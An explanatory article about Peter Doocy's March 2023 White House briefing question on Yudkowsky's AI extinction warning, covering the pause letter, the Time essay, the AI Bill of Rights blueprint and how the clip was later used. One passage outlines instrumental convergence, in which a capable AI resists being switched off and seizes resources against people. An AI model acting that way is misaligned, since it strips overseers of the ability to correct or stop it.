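# Peter Doocy's March 2023 White House question about AI and human extinction

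## The pause letter, the Time essay and the White House briefing

On the afternoon of Thursday 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about a warning that advanced artificial intelligence would kill everyone on Earth. People in the briefing room laughed, and Jean-Pierre joked about Doocy's delivery and said that the government had a "comprehensive process" in place. People have since used the video of this short exchange as evidence both that officials in Washington did not take AI risk seriously in early 2023 and that the risk of human extinction from AI had by then become a mainstream subject.

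Doocy drew on an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause and a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought the letter far too weak. Both had come out the day before. Jean-Pierre answered with a White House document from October 2022 about civil rights and automated systems. The three texts concern different dangers, which is not clear from the clip alone.

### The pause letter

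The letter was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its main request was that all AI laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a language model, earlier that month. Training is the stage at which a developer gives a model its abilities by running huge amounts of data through it on specialised chips, before anyone outside the company uses it.

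The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include every major developer. If the laboratories could not arrange that quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium, which made it a matter for the White House as well as the companies it addressed. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted lawmakers to set up regulators for AI, track large pools of computing power, establish liability for harm caused by AI and pay for technical safety research.

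The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), dated the day after the exchange, repeated that the pause would not affect products already on the market or most AI research and development.

The signatories asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or risk losing control of our civilization. The last two come close to extinction risk, but the letter doesn't contain the word "extinction" or any estimate of how likely such an outcome is. Someone worried only about disinformation and unemployment could have signed it in good conscience.

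The letter drew news coverage because of who signed it. An early Business Insider report gave a count of 1,125 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. The best-known researcher on the list was probably Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural-network methods behind systems like GPT-4. His own institute, Mila, announced his signing in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The number of signatures later passed 31,000.

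The Future of Life Institute dates the letter 22 March, but Yudkowsky, writing on 29 March, called it "published today", and Jean-Pierre said it was released "yesterday", according to the official White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). The text probably existed for a week before the public saw it. Either way, White House staff had had very little time to form a view of it.

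### Yudkowsky and the Time essay

Yudkowsky did not sign the pause letter. He was born in Chicago in 1979 and did not attend high school or college. He founded and still works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He studies alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend, including when it has become more capable than they are. He also started LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. He worked outside universities, but Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discuss his ideas in their undergraduate textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*.

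Time posted Yudkowsky's (2023) essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, at 6:01 p.m. on 29 March, about twenty and a half hours before Jean-Pierre entered the briefing room. Yudkowsky began by saying that he respected the people who had signed the pause letter and that a six-month pause was better than nothing. He had not signed because he thought they were understating the problem and "asking for too little to solve it".

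Yudkowsky then made the claim that Doocy took to the White House. He wrote that "many researchers steeped in these issues, including myself" expected that "the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI", "under anything remotely ...", was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". In the next sentence, which Fox News also printed in its report of the briefing, he called this "the obvious thing that would happen" rather than a remote chance.

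Yudkowsky's forecast was about a machine smarter than human beings. Nobody had built one, so the forecast did not cover GPT-4 or its contemporaries. He was close to certain of the forecast if developers went ahead with roughly the knowledge and methods of 2023.

The forecast that such a machine would kill people draws on an older worry in Yudkowsky's field, called instrumental convergence. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch you off. A very capable system whose designers had got its goals slightly wrong would therefore have reasons to work against people, even without malice.

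Yudkowsky argued that six months was too short a pause because of how long it could take to make superhuman AI safe, by which he meant only that it does not kill everybody. More than sixty years had passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and he thought safety could reasonably take at least half that time, or about thirty years. He also thought capabilities were already far ahead of alignment.

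Yudkowsky's other argument is that AI developers may not get to learn from their failures. When a bridge falls down, investigators find out why, and engineers build the next one better. If a superhuman AI kills everyone, nobody is left to investigate, so the first attempt has to work. In the TIME essay, he called getting anything right "on the first really critical try" an extraordinary thing to ask of science or engineering. He added that if AI developers had to meet even the lesser standards that apply to a bridge for a couple of thousand cars, the whole field would be shut down tomorrow.

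This argument holds only if failures in weaker systems teach developers too little to prevent the fatal one. Someone who expects a run of smaller, survivable accidents first, with developers learning from each, could accept Yudkowsky's figure of thirty years and still believe that there will be second tries. Russell and Norvig also question whether an AI could rapidly improve itself to far beyond human level. The mathematics of computation limits how efficiently any program can solve certain problems, and those limits might hold such a machine back. Neither objection shows that the danger is small, but both make it harder to get from "this could happen" to "this is the obvious thing that would happen", and Yudkowsky's policy depends heavily on the second claim.

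For the policy was drastic. Yudkowsky wanted the following:

- an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries;
- the closure of the large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used for training) on which companies build their strongest models;
- a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a system, which would come down over the years as better algorithms got more out of the same hardware;
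- a record of every GPU sold, and international agreements to keep the work from moving abroad.

Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the others should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was what it took to prevent large training runs. He was proposing how to enforce a future agreement and named no present target. Still, his proposal went much further than a voluntary six-month pause, mostly because he was nearly certain of extinction. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in ten might well want a treaty and still find the nuclear risk indefensible. At the briefing, Doocy mentioned the indefinite pause but not the airstrikes.

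### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

In reply, Jean-Pierre cited the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science. The office's staff spent a year gathering comments from the public, companies and researchers, and published the blueprint in October 2022, some weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The Blueprint contains five principles. People should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems through testing before release and monitoring afterwards. Algorithms should not discriminate by race, sex, age, disability or any other legally protected category. People should have a say in how others use data about them and be free from unchecked surveillance. They should know when an automated system is being used and get an explanation of how it contributed to a decision about them. Where appropriate,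 they should be able to opt out and reach a person who can fix mistakes.

Neither the foreword nor the principles mention extinction. The Office of Science and Technology Policy limited the document's scope to automated systems that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services. Loan decisions, hiring software and medical algorithms fit that description. The first principle includes the word "safe", and the accompanying handbook illustrates it with everyday problems. One example in the White House's *Safe and Effective Systems* is about cameras in delivery vans that wrongly penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, causing the drivers to lose a bonus.

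There is still some overlap with the pause letter. The first principle includes independent evaluation and the possibility "of not deploying the system or removing a system from use". An official who had read both documents could fairly say that they raised some of the same concerns. There is almost no overlap with the Time essay, because Yudkowsky wanted to stop training, and a test before deployment comes after training.

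The Blueprint was also non-binding. It states on its second page that it "does not constitute U.S. government policy" and that federal agencies need not comply with it. The White House announced agency actions alongside the Blueprint, and described them as a down payment and the start of a long process. So some federal work on AI was under way in March 2023, though it had begun as a civil rights project.

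### The briefing, the press secretary and the reporter

A White House press briefing is a televised question session, usually held in the early afternoon in the James S. Brady Press Briefing Room. The room has seven rows of seven seats, each assigned to a news organisation. In *Office of the Press Secretary*, the political scientist Martha Joynt Kumar (2024) describes the person at the podium as having three constituents (the president, the White House staff and the reporters) and one boss, the president. Everything said at the briefing is on the record, and the press office issues a transcript.

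A press secretary can state the president's position, pass on facts that officials have checked, and announce decisions the president has already made, but cannot make policy on the spot. According to Kumar, few official announcements happen at the briefing, since the White House can send an email or stage an event instead. If President Biden had decided to back a moratorium on AI training, it would have been odd to announce it in reply to a reporter near the end of a long briefing.

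Former press secretaries told Kumar that bluffing is a serious error when there is no position to give, and that there are many ways to say "I don't know". Pete Roussel, a press aide to Ronald Reagan, once faced a newspaper report that two of the president's senior aides were about to move to new posts. He did not know whether it was true, so he and Reagan settled on a line about not commenting on speculation. Such an answer protects the speaker whether a lot is happening behind the scenes or nothing is, and a listener cannot tell which.

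Mike McCurry, Bill Clinton's press secretary, also recommended humour for calming a tense room. He admitted that the mixture of roles unsettled the public, because "one minute you're joking about something" and the next you are issuing a challenge to a foreign government. These accounts come from people who evaded questions themselves and may be inclined to excuse it, but they are still a reason to be careful about inferring a president's views from a joke at the podium.

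Jean-Pierre had been press secretary for about ten months. She was the deputy until Biden chose her in May 2022 to succeed Jen Psaki, and she became the first Black and first openly LGBTQ+ person in the role, as DW reported in *Biden names first Black press secretary of White House* (2022). Her job didn't require her to know the arguments about superhuman AI, and the topic was hardly routine for the briefing room.

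Doocy joined Fox News in 2009 and covered Biden's 2020 campaign before moving to the White House beat in January 2021. Fox News, in its profile *Peter Doocy*, lists his questions on the southern border, vaccine mandates and the withdrawal from Afghanistan among those that made headlines. He was known for sparring with the administration, and by 2023 reporters in the room were used to some theatre when he asked a question. In January 2022 a live microphone caught Biden insulting him with a vulgarity, and within days Michael Grynbaum of The New York Times described the two men as having a rivalry everyone could love.

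The 30 March briefing began at 2:32 p.m. and dealt mostly with grim news. Russia had just detained Evan Gershkovich, a Wall Street Journal reporter, on espionage charges that Jean-Pierre called ridiculous. Three nine-year-olds had died in a school shooting in Nashville that Monday, and nine soldiers from Fort Campbell had been killed in an accident. Reporters also asked about bank failures, attacks on American troops in Syria, immigration and the federal debt limit. Just before Doocy's turn, a reporter asked whether the president would attend a baseball game, acknowledging that it was "not a life-or-death question", according to the White House transcript.

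## What was said in the briefing room, and how it was first reported

The mood had lightened by the time Jean-Pierre called on Doocy. Kevin McCarthy, the Republican Speaker of the House, had offered to bring "soft food" to a lunch with Biden, an apparent dig at the president's age, and Jean-Pierre had replied that Biden could pick out his own Starbucks. A reporter then asked about Biden missing baseball's Opening Day for the third year in a row. Jean-Pierre laughed and agreed that it was "not life or death". Doocy began speaking seven seconds later, according to the timings in Roll Call's *Press Briefing* (2023). His questions and her answers lasted two and a half minutes of a 56-minute briefing.

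### Two and a half minutes on AI

Doocy started with the pause letter. According to the official White House transcript, he said that "one thousand of the world's smartest people" saw profound risks to society and humanity in AI and wanted the government to regulate it. "Will you?" he asked. That figure roughly matches the early signature count in Business Insider. He left out the letter's main request, the pause, so Jean-Pierre never had to say whether the government supported it.

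She checked that he meant "the letter that was released yesterday" and then gave her longest answer of the exchange, about 45 seconds. She said that the Blueprint already addressed a number of the challenges raised in the letter, and that a "comprehensive process" was under way to produce "a cohesive federal government approach to AI-related risks and opportunities". She said she had nothing to announce, and she neither promised regulation nor ruled it out. The transcript shows no laughter up to this point.

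Doocy then said that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was warning of what would happen without "an indefinite pause on AI development". He said he was quoting and read out, "literally everyone on Earth will die." He then asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The White House transcript records laughter in the room, followed by a laugh from Jean-Pierre. Her whole reply was, "Your delivery, Peter, is quite — it's quite something."

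Doocy tried again: "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Jean-Pierre said she could say only that a comprehensive process was in place, and she brought up the Blueprint a second time. "We have seen the letter," she said. "We understand what their concerns are." She mentioned the comprehensive process once more and said the White House would "let that flow".

Doocy then asked whether Biden worried that AI "could become self-aware". Jean-Pierre cited the comprehensive process for the fifth and last time. "We are taking this very seriously," she said, adding that she didn't want to "get ahead of our findings". She then went back to teasing him, referring to AI risks "as you just laid out in a very dramatic way". People laughed again, and Doocy cut off her next sentence to ask whether anything was more dramatic than "literally everyone on Earth will die". People laughed a third time at his question and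 a fourth at her answer, "Pretty dramatic". She told him, "Thank you for the drama," and called on someone else.

The next reporter said, "Sorry, a little more serious topic," and asked whether anyone from the US government had managed to reach Gershkovich in Russia. The reporter apparently felt that the last couple of minutes had not been very serious, but may have been referring to the joking rather than the subject of AI. A colleague in Russian custody would also have seemed more serious than almost anything else to the journalists in the room.

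### What Doocy left out of Yudkowsky's claim

Doocy quoted six words from the TIME essay exactly, but he put his own condition in front of them. In the essay, everyone's death was the most likely result of building a superhuman AI under current conditions, whereas Doocy said everyone would die unless AI development was paused indefinitely.

Doocy's question left out the most important part of Yudkowsky's warning, which was that it concerned superhuman AI. Someone who knew AI mainly as ChatGPT could have taken Doocy to mean that chatbots were about to kill everybody, and might reasonably have found that funny. Yudkowsky also allowed that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, given enough precision, preparation and new science. Doocy had no room for that, or for any reason why the deaths would happen, and without the argument such an extreme conclusion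 sounds a good deal stranger.

Doocy also changed "most likely" to "will", but it would be unfair to fault him for that, because Yudkowsky did the same. Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that "if we go ahead on this everyone will die". On 31 March, in a note answering critics, he summarised the article as a claim that everyone would die if anybody built a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions, though he kept both conditions that Doocy had removed.

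Doocy's last substantive question, about self-aware AI, moved further from the essay and toward an idea that many people know mostly from science fiction. Yudkowsky had written that "none of this danger depends on" whether AIs are or can be conscious. He warned of extinction by a system that is very good at reaching its goals, whether or not it has any inner life. He treated self-awareness as a separate moral problem, because developers might create minds that deserve rights without anyone being able to tell.

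### Which letter Jean-Pierre had seen

When Jean-Pierre said "We have seen the letter," she meant the pause letter, though in a short clip she seems to be responding to the warning of extinction. The pause letter was the only letter anyone had mentioned, she had confirmed in her first answer that she meant that one, and "their concerns" fits a long list of signatories better than one man's magazine article. Doocy had not named Yudkowsky or Time, or said where the expert had issued the warning. Jean-Pierre may have assumed that it came from the letter, or she may never have heard of the essay, which was less than a day old.

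Either way, Jean-Pierre did not say whether the essay's claim was true, though Doocy's "But is it?" was a fair and direct question. Someone could understand the concerns of the pause letter's signatories and have no view on Yudkowsky's.

That doesn't show much contempt. Earlier in the same briefing, a reporter asked whether the administration considered Gershkovich wrongfully held, which is a formal designation. Jean-Pierre answered that the State Department had a process and that "we're going to let that process move forward". She had opened the briefing with his case, so she was clearly not indifferent to it. She talked about process when she had no decision to report. But she did say which department was handling Gershkovich's case, while on AI she named no agency, official or deadline, so listeners couldn't check how much was going on.

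She did, however, know about the pause letter and when it had come out, and she had a polished sentence ready about "appropriate prudence and safety". By contrast, when a reporter asked later in the briefing about Tesla's plans for a factory with a Chinese battery company, she said she had not seen the reporting and would have to check with her team. White House staff had probably prepared her for a question about the letter within a day of its release, but nothing in her answers suggests that they had prepared her for one about extinction.

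"We are taking this very seriously" is harder to weigh. It is her only direct statement about the administration's attitude, so anyone who uses the clip as proof that the White House dismissed AI risk ought to quote it. But a press secretary could say the same about almost any subject, and "this" could mean anything from biased hiring software to the loss of human control.

### The first news reports

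Fox News, Doocy's own network, filled in much of what he had left out. *White House responds to concerns about AI development* named Yudkowsky, introduced him as a decision theorist and printed his sentence with its conditions intact. It dated the briefing correctly and included the line about taking the matter very seriously. It criticized the White House on policy, saying it "remains largely on the sidelines" while senators from both parties wanted oversight of AI. The article mentioned Jean-Pierre's laugh but nobody else's, which made her seem more alone in laughing than she was.

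The same article ended its account of the White House by reporting that Jean-Pierre had referred Fox's questions about AI to the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security and foreign policy. More than 24 hours later, the council had not commented, despite signalling that it would reply quickly. This referral probably came before Doocy's question. An earlier Fox News story, *Elon Musk's call to pause AI developments 'exactly correct'*, describes a referral in nearly the same words and dates it to Wednesday morning, before Time posted the essay and more than a day before the briefing. If both articles describe the same request, the council had been asked only whether the government was worried about AI and wanted to regulate it, and nobody had yet asked it about Yudkowsky. Its lack of comment looks like a refusal to respond to Doocy because the article reports it after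 the briefing.

Mediaite, a website that covers politics and the news media, treated the exchange as comedy. The full headline of its story, *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room*, described a grilling about a "Robot Apocalypse", and the story presented Jean-Pierre's remark about Doocy's delivery as a compliment. Mediaite's own transcript began with the extinction question, so it omitted his earlier question about regulation and the long answer to it, and it included only fragments about the Blueprint and the comprehensive process. It did include "We are taking this very seriously". The story did not name Yudkowsky.

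Mediaite also said that the briefing took place on Friday. So did *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* (Asher, 2023), a write-up of the exchange on the British news site The Independent on Saturday 1 April. The briefing was on Thursday, but Jean-Pierre closed it by wishing everyone a great weekend, which may have misled people who watched the video later.

The wrong date does little harm, but Asher also misidentified the letter. He wrote that the White House had seen "the letter from the institute", meaning MIRI, and understood its concern. Jean-Pierre had been talking about the pause letter, which Asher correctly credited to the Future of Life Institute further down without noticing that it was the same letter. Anyone relying on his article would have concluded that the White House had read and acknowledged a warning of human extinction, which is close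 to the opposite of what happened.

Asher also made smaller errors. He reported Jean-Pierre as saying that a "comprehensive blueprint" had been in place since October. She had mentioned a blueprint from October and a process that was still going on, and combining the two made a non-binding document sound like a finished plan. He attributed Doocy's words about an indefinite pause to the expert by putting them inside the quotation. He also left out Jean-Pierre's statement that the administration was taking the matter very seriously, while the headline led with her laugh.

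### What people were laughing at

The written records agree that people laughed at the extinction question, but they differ on when.

| Point in the exchange | White House transcript | Mediaite transcript |
|---|---|---|
| After Doocy reads "literally everyone on Earth will die" | no mark | laughter |
| After "Would you agree that does not sound good?" | laughter | laughter |
| After Jean-Pierre says "in a very dramatic way" | laughter | no mark |
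| After Doocy repeats the quotation | laughter | no mark |
| After Jean-Pierre says "Pretty dramatic" | laughter | no mark |

Other transcripts don't resolve the disagreement about laughter. The transcription company Rev (2023) marked none in the exchange, but it also left out Jean-Pierre's laugh at the baseball question, so its transcribers probably ignored laughter. Roll Call's transcript has the same laughter marks as the White House's and the same mistake of attributing the baseball question to Jean-Pierre herself (Rev attributes it to "George"). Roll Call evidently copied the official text and added timings, so its agreement isn't independent confirmation.

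The timing of the first laugh helps indicate what people found funny. If they laughed the moment Doocy finished the quotation, they were laughing at the idea of everyone dying or at how he read it out. If they waited for "Would you agree that does not sound good?", they were more likely laughing at the understatement, which sounds like a deadpan joke whether or not Doocy meant it as one. A single laugh may also have begun after the quotation and grown after the follow-up, and one transcriber may have marked it once and another twice.

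The later laughs are weaker evidence about what people thought of the idea, because by then "dramatic" had become a running joke between two people used to sparring in public. The White House transcript records no laughter after "It sounds crazy. But is it?" or after the question about self-aware AI, which raised equally strange possibilities without a punchline. This is only weak evidence that people were reacting to the delivery, because someone who finds an idea absurd won't necessarily laugh every time it comes up.

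Jean-Pierre pointed to Doocy's delivery. She may have been sincere, but she also had a good reason to talk about his manner, because she had no position on human extinction to offer. The White House video, which Mediaite ran with its story, shows more clearly than any transcript when each laugh began and how loud it was. It doesn't show why people laughed, and people also laugh because they are nervous or because the person next to them is laughing. Most of the people in the seats worked for news organisations, and Jean-Pierre is the only member of the administration whose laugh any of these accounts mentions.

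## How the clip was used afterwards

The next morning, people began to read a larger meaning into the exchange. Besides the news reports, at least six later works use it: a forum comment, an opinion piece, a newsletter, a magazine profile, an encyclopedia article and an online interview show. Three are by people who already feared that AI could kill everyone, and only those three treat the laughter as a sign that nobody was listening. The count excludes social media, where short videos mostly circulate.

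### The comparison with *Don't Look Up*

On 31 March 2023, Greg Colbourn commented about the clip on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. Under a post about Yudkowsky's essay, he wrote that the clip was "like something straight out of the film Don't Look Up", a satire, and that he hoped for a better ending.

In that film, released in late 2021, two astronomers discover a comet that is about to wipe out humanity, but television presenters joke about it and politicians put their own interests first. The White House calls off a mission to deflect the comet because a technology billionaire wants to mine it, and the comet hits the Earth.

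Colbourn already had strong views when he saw the clip. The day before, he had written that the essay left him in tears and ended his comment with "Shut it all down." Anyone who already accepts Yudkowsky's forecast will find the laughter appalling, because they will see people laughing at their own deaths.

The comparison assumes that the forecast is correct, though. In the film, the astronomers can calculate the comet's path and the audience knows they are right, so anyone who laughs at them looks foolish. The evidence about AI was much less certain. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) applied the film to the reception of AI risk in general. His main evidence was a survey in which half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. That result is alarming and would justify a lot of government work, but it is a survey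 of opinion, and 10% is far below Yudkowsky's near certainty.

Tegmark pointed out that the astronomers also have a workable plan for deflecting the comet, but admitted that he and his fellow AI safety researchers had no trustworthy plan for making superhuman AI safe. Yudkowsky would answer that not building it is a plan. But AI is already useful to a great many people, whereas a comet is worth nothing to most, so stopping AI would mean giving up far more than the film's president had to.

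### The clip in a 2026 interview

*I Challenged DON’T LOOK UP’s Screenwriter to Look Up At AGI* (2026) showed the clip alongside scenes from the film. In it, Liron Shapira interviewed David Sirota, a journalist and former speechwriter for Senator Bernie Sanders who helped come up with the film's story. Despite the title, Adam McKay wrote the screenplay. Shapira hosts *Doom Debates*, an online show meant to raise awareness of "imminent extinction" from AI, and puts the chance of doom at 50%.

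The clip first appears in the opening montage. The film's lead astronomer announces the comet, Shapira tells Sirota that he is in the position of the film's scientists, and Sirota agrees that the danger should be "front of mind". Doocy then says everyone will die, and Jean-Pierre remarks on his delivery. Sirota then calls something "insane" and says it makes him feel he is inside his own movie.

In the full interview, Sirota's words before and after the clip belong to a single answer, in which he calls the Trump administration's attempt to block regulation of AI insane. The montage inserts Jean-Pierre, Biden's press secretary in 2023, into this complaint about Trump's policy in 2026, so a viewer could easily take the remark as Sirota's verdict on her. It does keep the words "Trump administration", so an attentive viewer could work out what he meant.

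A longer version of the clip appears about 33 minutes into the interview. Set against the White House transcript, the two versions keep and drop the following:

| Line in the exchange | Opening montage | Middle of the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Doocy's question about regulation and Jean-Pierre's long answer | dropped | dropped |
| The expert's institute and the "indefinite pause" | dropped | kept |
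| "literally everyone on Earth will die" | kept | kept |
| "Would you agree that does not sound good?" | dropped | dropped |
| Jean-Pierre's remark about Doocy's delivery | kept | kept |
| "It sounds crazy. But is it?" | dropped | dropped |
| "We have seen the letter. We understand what their concerns are." | dropped | kept |
| Doocy's question about self-aware AI | dropped | dropped |
| "We are taking this very seriously." | dropped | dropped |
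| The blueprint from October and not getting "ahead of our findings" | dropped | kept |

The most important omission is Doocy's deadpan follow-up, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" Without it, Jean-Pierre seems to answer a prediction of universal death with a joke. In the briefing room, she was replying to the follow-up, which also drew the first laugh recorded in the official transcript.

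The longer version also joins parts of her answers to three questions, so she seems to give one continuous reply to the warning of extinction. The last part starts right after she said "We are taking this very seriously," so it leaves out her only direct statement about the administration's attitude.

Someone who knows the exchange only from this interview would have good reason to think Jean-Pierre was more dismissive than she was. Shapira may not have meant to mislead anyone, though. The longer version lasts about 25 seconds, and much of what is missing is Jean-Pierre repeating that there was a comprehensive process. One of the cuts helps her by removing "But is it?", the question she failed to answer.

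Sirota never comments on the clip. Just before it, he complains that people don't listen to warnings, and just after it, he blames greed and the fear of falling behind China. He may not have seen the clip, since an editor could have added it later. The interview therefore doesn't show that Sirota, one of the film's creators, thinks the briefing resembled the film.

His own views are milder than the montage suggests. He told Shapira that the film was "supposed to be cautionary" and was not a prophecy. He gave *WarGames*, a 1983 film about a computer in control of nuclear weapons, as an example of a warning that worked, saying it had frightened Ronald Reagan and led to new laws on computer security. He said he was ultimately "not a doomer", mainly because people have had nuclear weapons for some 80 years without destroying the world.

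Sirota put his "P(Doom)" at "way higher than 10%". Shapira had defined the term as the probability "that we're doomed", without limiting it to AI, and Sirota had been talking about nuclear weapons and climate change as well. When Shapira asked what the most likely cause would be if humans were gone by 2100, Sirota said he might have picked AI a few weeks earlier but was now more worried about nuclear war. He found the idea of superhuman AI terrifying, but didn't feel qualified to judge how realistic it was.

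### The question as a breakthrough

Colbourn also saw good news in the briefing, where the warning got a laugh but had reached the White House for the first time. Four minutes after comparing the briefing to *Don't Look Up*, he said that things seemed to be going "at least a bit better" than Yudkowsky had thought a month earlier. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, agreed.

Users on the forum were hopeful that day and saw almost any attention from powerful people as progress. jacquesthibs, who had posted the essay there, had at first feared that it would alienate people. By 31 March he was beginning to see a path to far more investment in alignment, partly because Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, had started following Yudkowsky on Twitter.

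A 2023 TIME profile of Yudkowsky briefly mentions that his essay "was referenced" at the briefing, but leaves out the laughter and Jean-Pierre's answer. "Referenced" slightly overstates what happened, because Doocy named neither Yudkowsky nor TIME. The magazine had published the essay and had an obvious interest in its reach.

The rest of the profile suggests that attention had been building for some time. In April 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new mission was "Death With Dignity" and put humanity's chance of survival at 0%. In February 2023, weeks before the essay, he went on the cryptocurrency podcast *Bankless* expecting to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void", and was surprised that the hosts listened. He later appeared on a podcast hosted by Dan Crenshaw, a Republican member of Congress. That appearance is probably better evidence that his ideas had reached Washington, since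 a lawmaker had chosen to listen to him.

Yudkowsky was only slightly more hopeful. According to TIME, he still thought there was a 99% chance that AI would wipe out humanity.

As of 1 December 2026, Wikipedia's article on Yudkowsky says the essay helped make alignment a mainstream subject and prompted a journalist to question President Biden about AI safety at a press briefing. The article is wrong about Biden, because Doocy put his questions to Jean-Pierre. It cites a FiveThirtyEight video from 10 April 2023 by Nate Silver, the site's founder.

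A reporter did ask Biden about AI on 4 April, five days after the exchange, at a meeting with his science advisers. According to the American Presidency Project, an online archive of presidential documents, the reporter asked whether he thought AI was dangerous. "It remains to be seen," Biden replied. "It could be." Somebody may have merged the two events, but this is a guess.

The error exaggerates the breakthrough, since a question to the president himself would have been a bigger milestone. The claim that the essay led to the question is partly right. Doocy began with the pause letter, which was getting plenty of coverage. He might well have asked about AI if Yudkowsky had written nothing, but he would hardly have asked about the death of everyone on Earth.

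At the time, one person wrote in the LessWrong discussion *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that until that week nobody who could plausibly claim to be a world leader had known about the debate. Another replied that this was too strong because the press had covered AI risk for a decade, citing Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014, Bill Gates in 2015 and Henry Kissinger in 2018. It seems unlikely that every senior official had missed all of this. Hearing the claim about extinction put so bluntly in the White House briefing room was new in March 2023.

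### How much a joke about delivery can show

Jean-Pierre joked about how Doocy spoke but never gave an opinion on what he had quoted, which weakens both uses of the clip. Mediaite also attributed the laughter to Doocy's "dramatic questioning". A person can laugh at a reporter's manner and still worry about his subject, so the laughter is poor evidence that the government had dismissed the risk.

A small experiment on the forum gives this objection some support. On the day of the briefing, a user called lilly reported sending Yudkowsky's essay to four friends who did not work on AI or belong to the effective altruism movement. All four favoured slowing AI development or adding safeguards. Two thought the essay overwrought because steps were missing from the argument, and another compared disagreeing with Yudkowsky to anti-vaxxers arguing with virologists. The sample was tiny and unrepresentative.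 But the friends had read the argument in private, while the people in the briefing room heard six words of it from a reporter known for theatrics, which may explain much of the difference in their reactions.

The objection doesn't excuse everyone in the room. Doocy asked directly whether the warning was crazy, and Jean-Pierre didn't answer. No other reporter pressed her on it. Later questions were about a Tesla factory, a reported phone call between Biden and the head of Vietnam's Communist Party, and whether Biden would meet the man who inspired the film *Hotel Rwanda*. Reporters come with their own questions and may get only one turn, so the lack of follow-up is weak evidence, and it concerns the press more than the government.

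RealClearBooks' *Open the AI Doors* (2023), by an optimist about AI, was one piece that blamed the press. It attributed the laughter to the "White House press corps". The writer "saw nothing to chuckle at", worrying that dire warnings might lead to a pause in a technology that could greatly improve people's lives. The piece also repeated Doocy's version of Yudkowsky's claim, that everyone will die unless development is paused or halted, and left out the condition about superhuman AI.

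The same objection weakens the reading of the clip as a breakthrough. If people were mostly enjoying Doocy's performance, the warning reached the White House as material for a joke. In that case, the question is evidence that the warning had become newsworthy, but not that anyone at the White House had begun to believe it.

Two months later, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, used the clip more hopefully. In late May 2023 the heads of the leading AI laboratories signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Mowshowitz welcomed the statement in *AI 14 A Very Good Sentence* (2023) and took it as a sign of hope that "no one laughed" when the question came up at the White House this time. But the different reaction may not mean that anyone at the White House had changed their mind about the risk. A warning from the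 companies' own chief executives is harder to laugh at than one from an unnamed expert, and nobody had followed it with "Would you agree that does not sound good?"

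## What the White House did and said about AI risk after the laughter

On 4 April 2023, five days after the exchange, Jean-Pierre announced that Biden was about to discuss AI with the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of scientists, engineers and doctors. The meeting would cover the risks and opportunities of AI "for individuals, society, and national security", according to the White House transcript of the briefing.

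A reporter pointed out that shares in AI companies had fallen that day and asked whether the companies had anything to fear from the meeting. Jean-Pierre had nothing to announce. "I know there were questions about enforcing a moratorium," she added, and then repeated her line about a comprehensive process, which she said she had mentioned the week before. The transcript marks her laughing elsewhere in the briefing but not here, though a question about share prices was unlikely to prompt laughter.

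Biden's list of dangers was close to the Blueprint's. In *Remarks by President Biden in Meeting with the President's Council of Advisors* (The White House, 2023), he talked about rights, safety, privacy, bias and disinformation, and cited social media's effect on young people's mental health as a warning. He said companies had to make sure their products were safe before releasing them, and he wanted Congress to pass a privacy law. Miller noted in *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products* (2023) that Arati Prabhakar, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, co-chaired the council. Her office had published the Blueprint, which probably explains the resemblance.

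A month later, on 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House, and Biden dropped in. Harris said afterwards that AI could threaten safety and security, civil rights, privacy and trust in democracy. Her list was broader than the Blueprint's but did not include extinction. Later that month, two of the executives she met, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed a statement warning of the risk of extinction from AI.

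### The Statement on AI Risk

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published that warning, the one-sentence statement that Mowshowitz welcomed, on 30 May 2023. It puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 professors of AI signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, then the two most-cited computer scientists. Critics suspected that the companies wanted publicity, or rules that would suit them, and some thought the statement distracted from harm AI was already doing.

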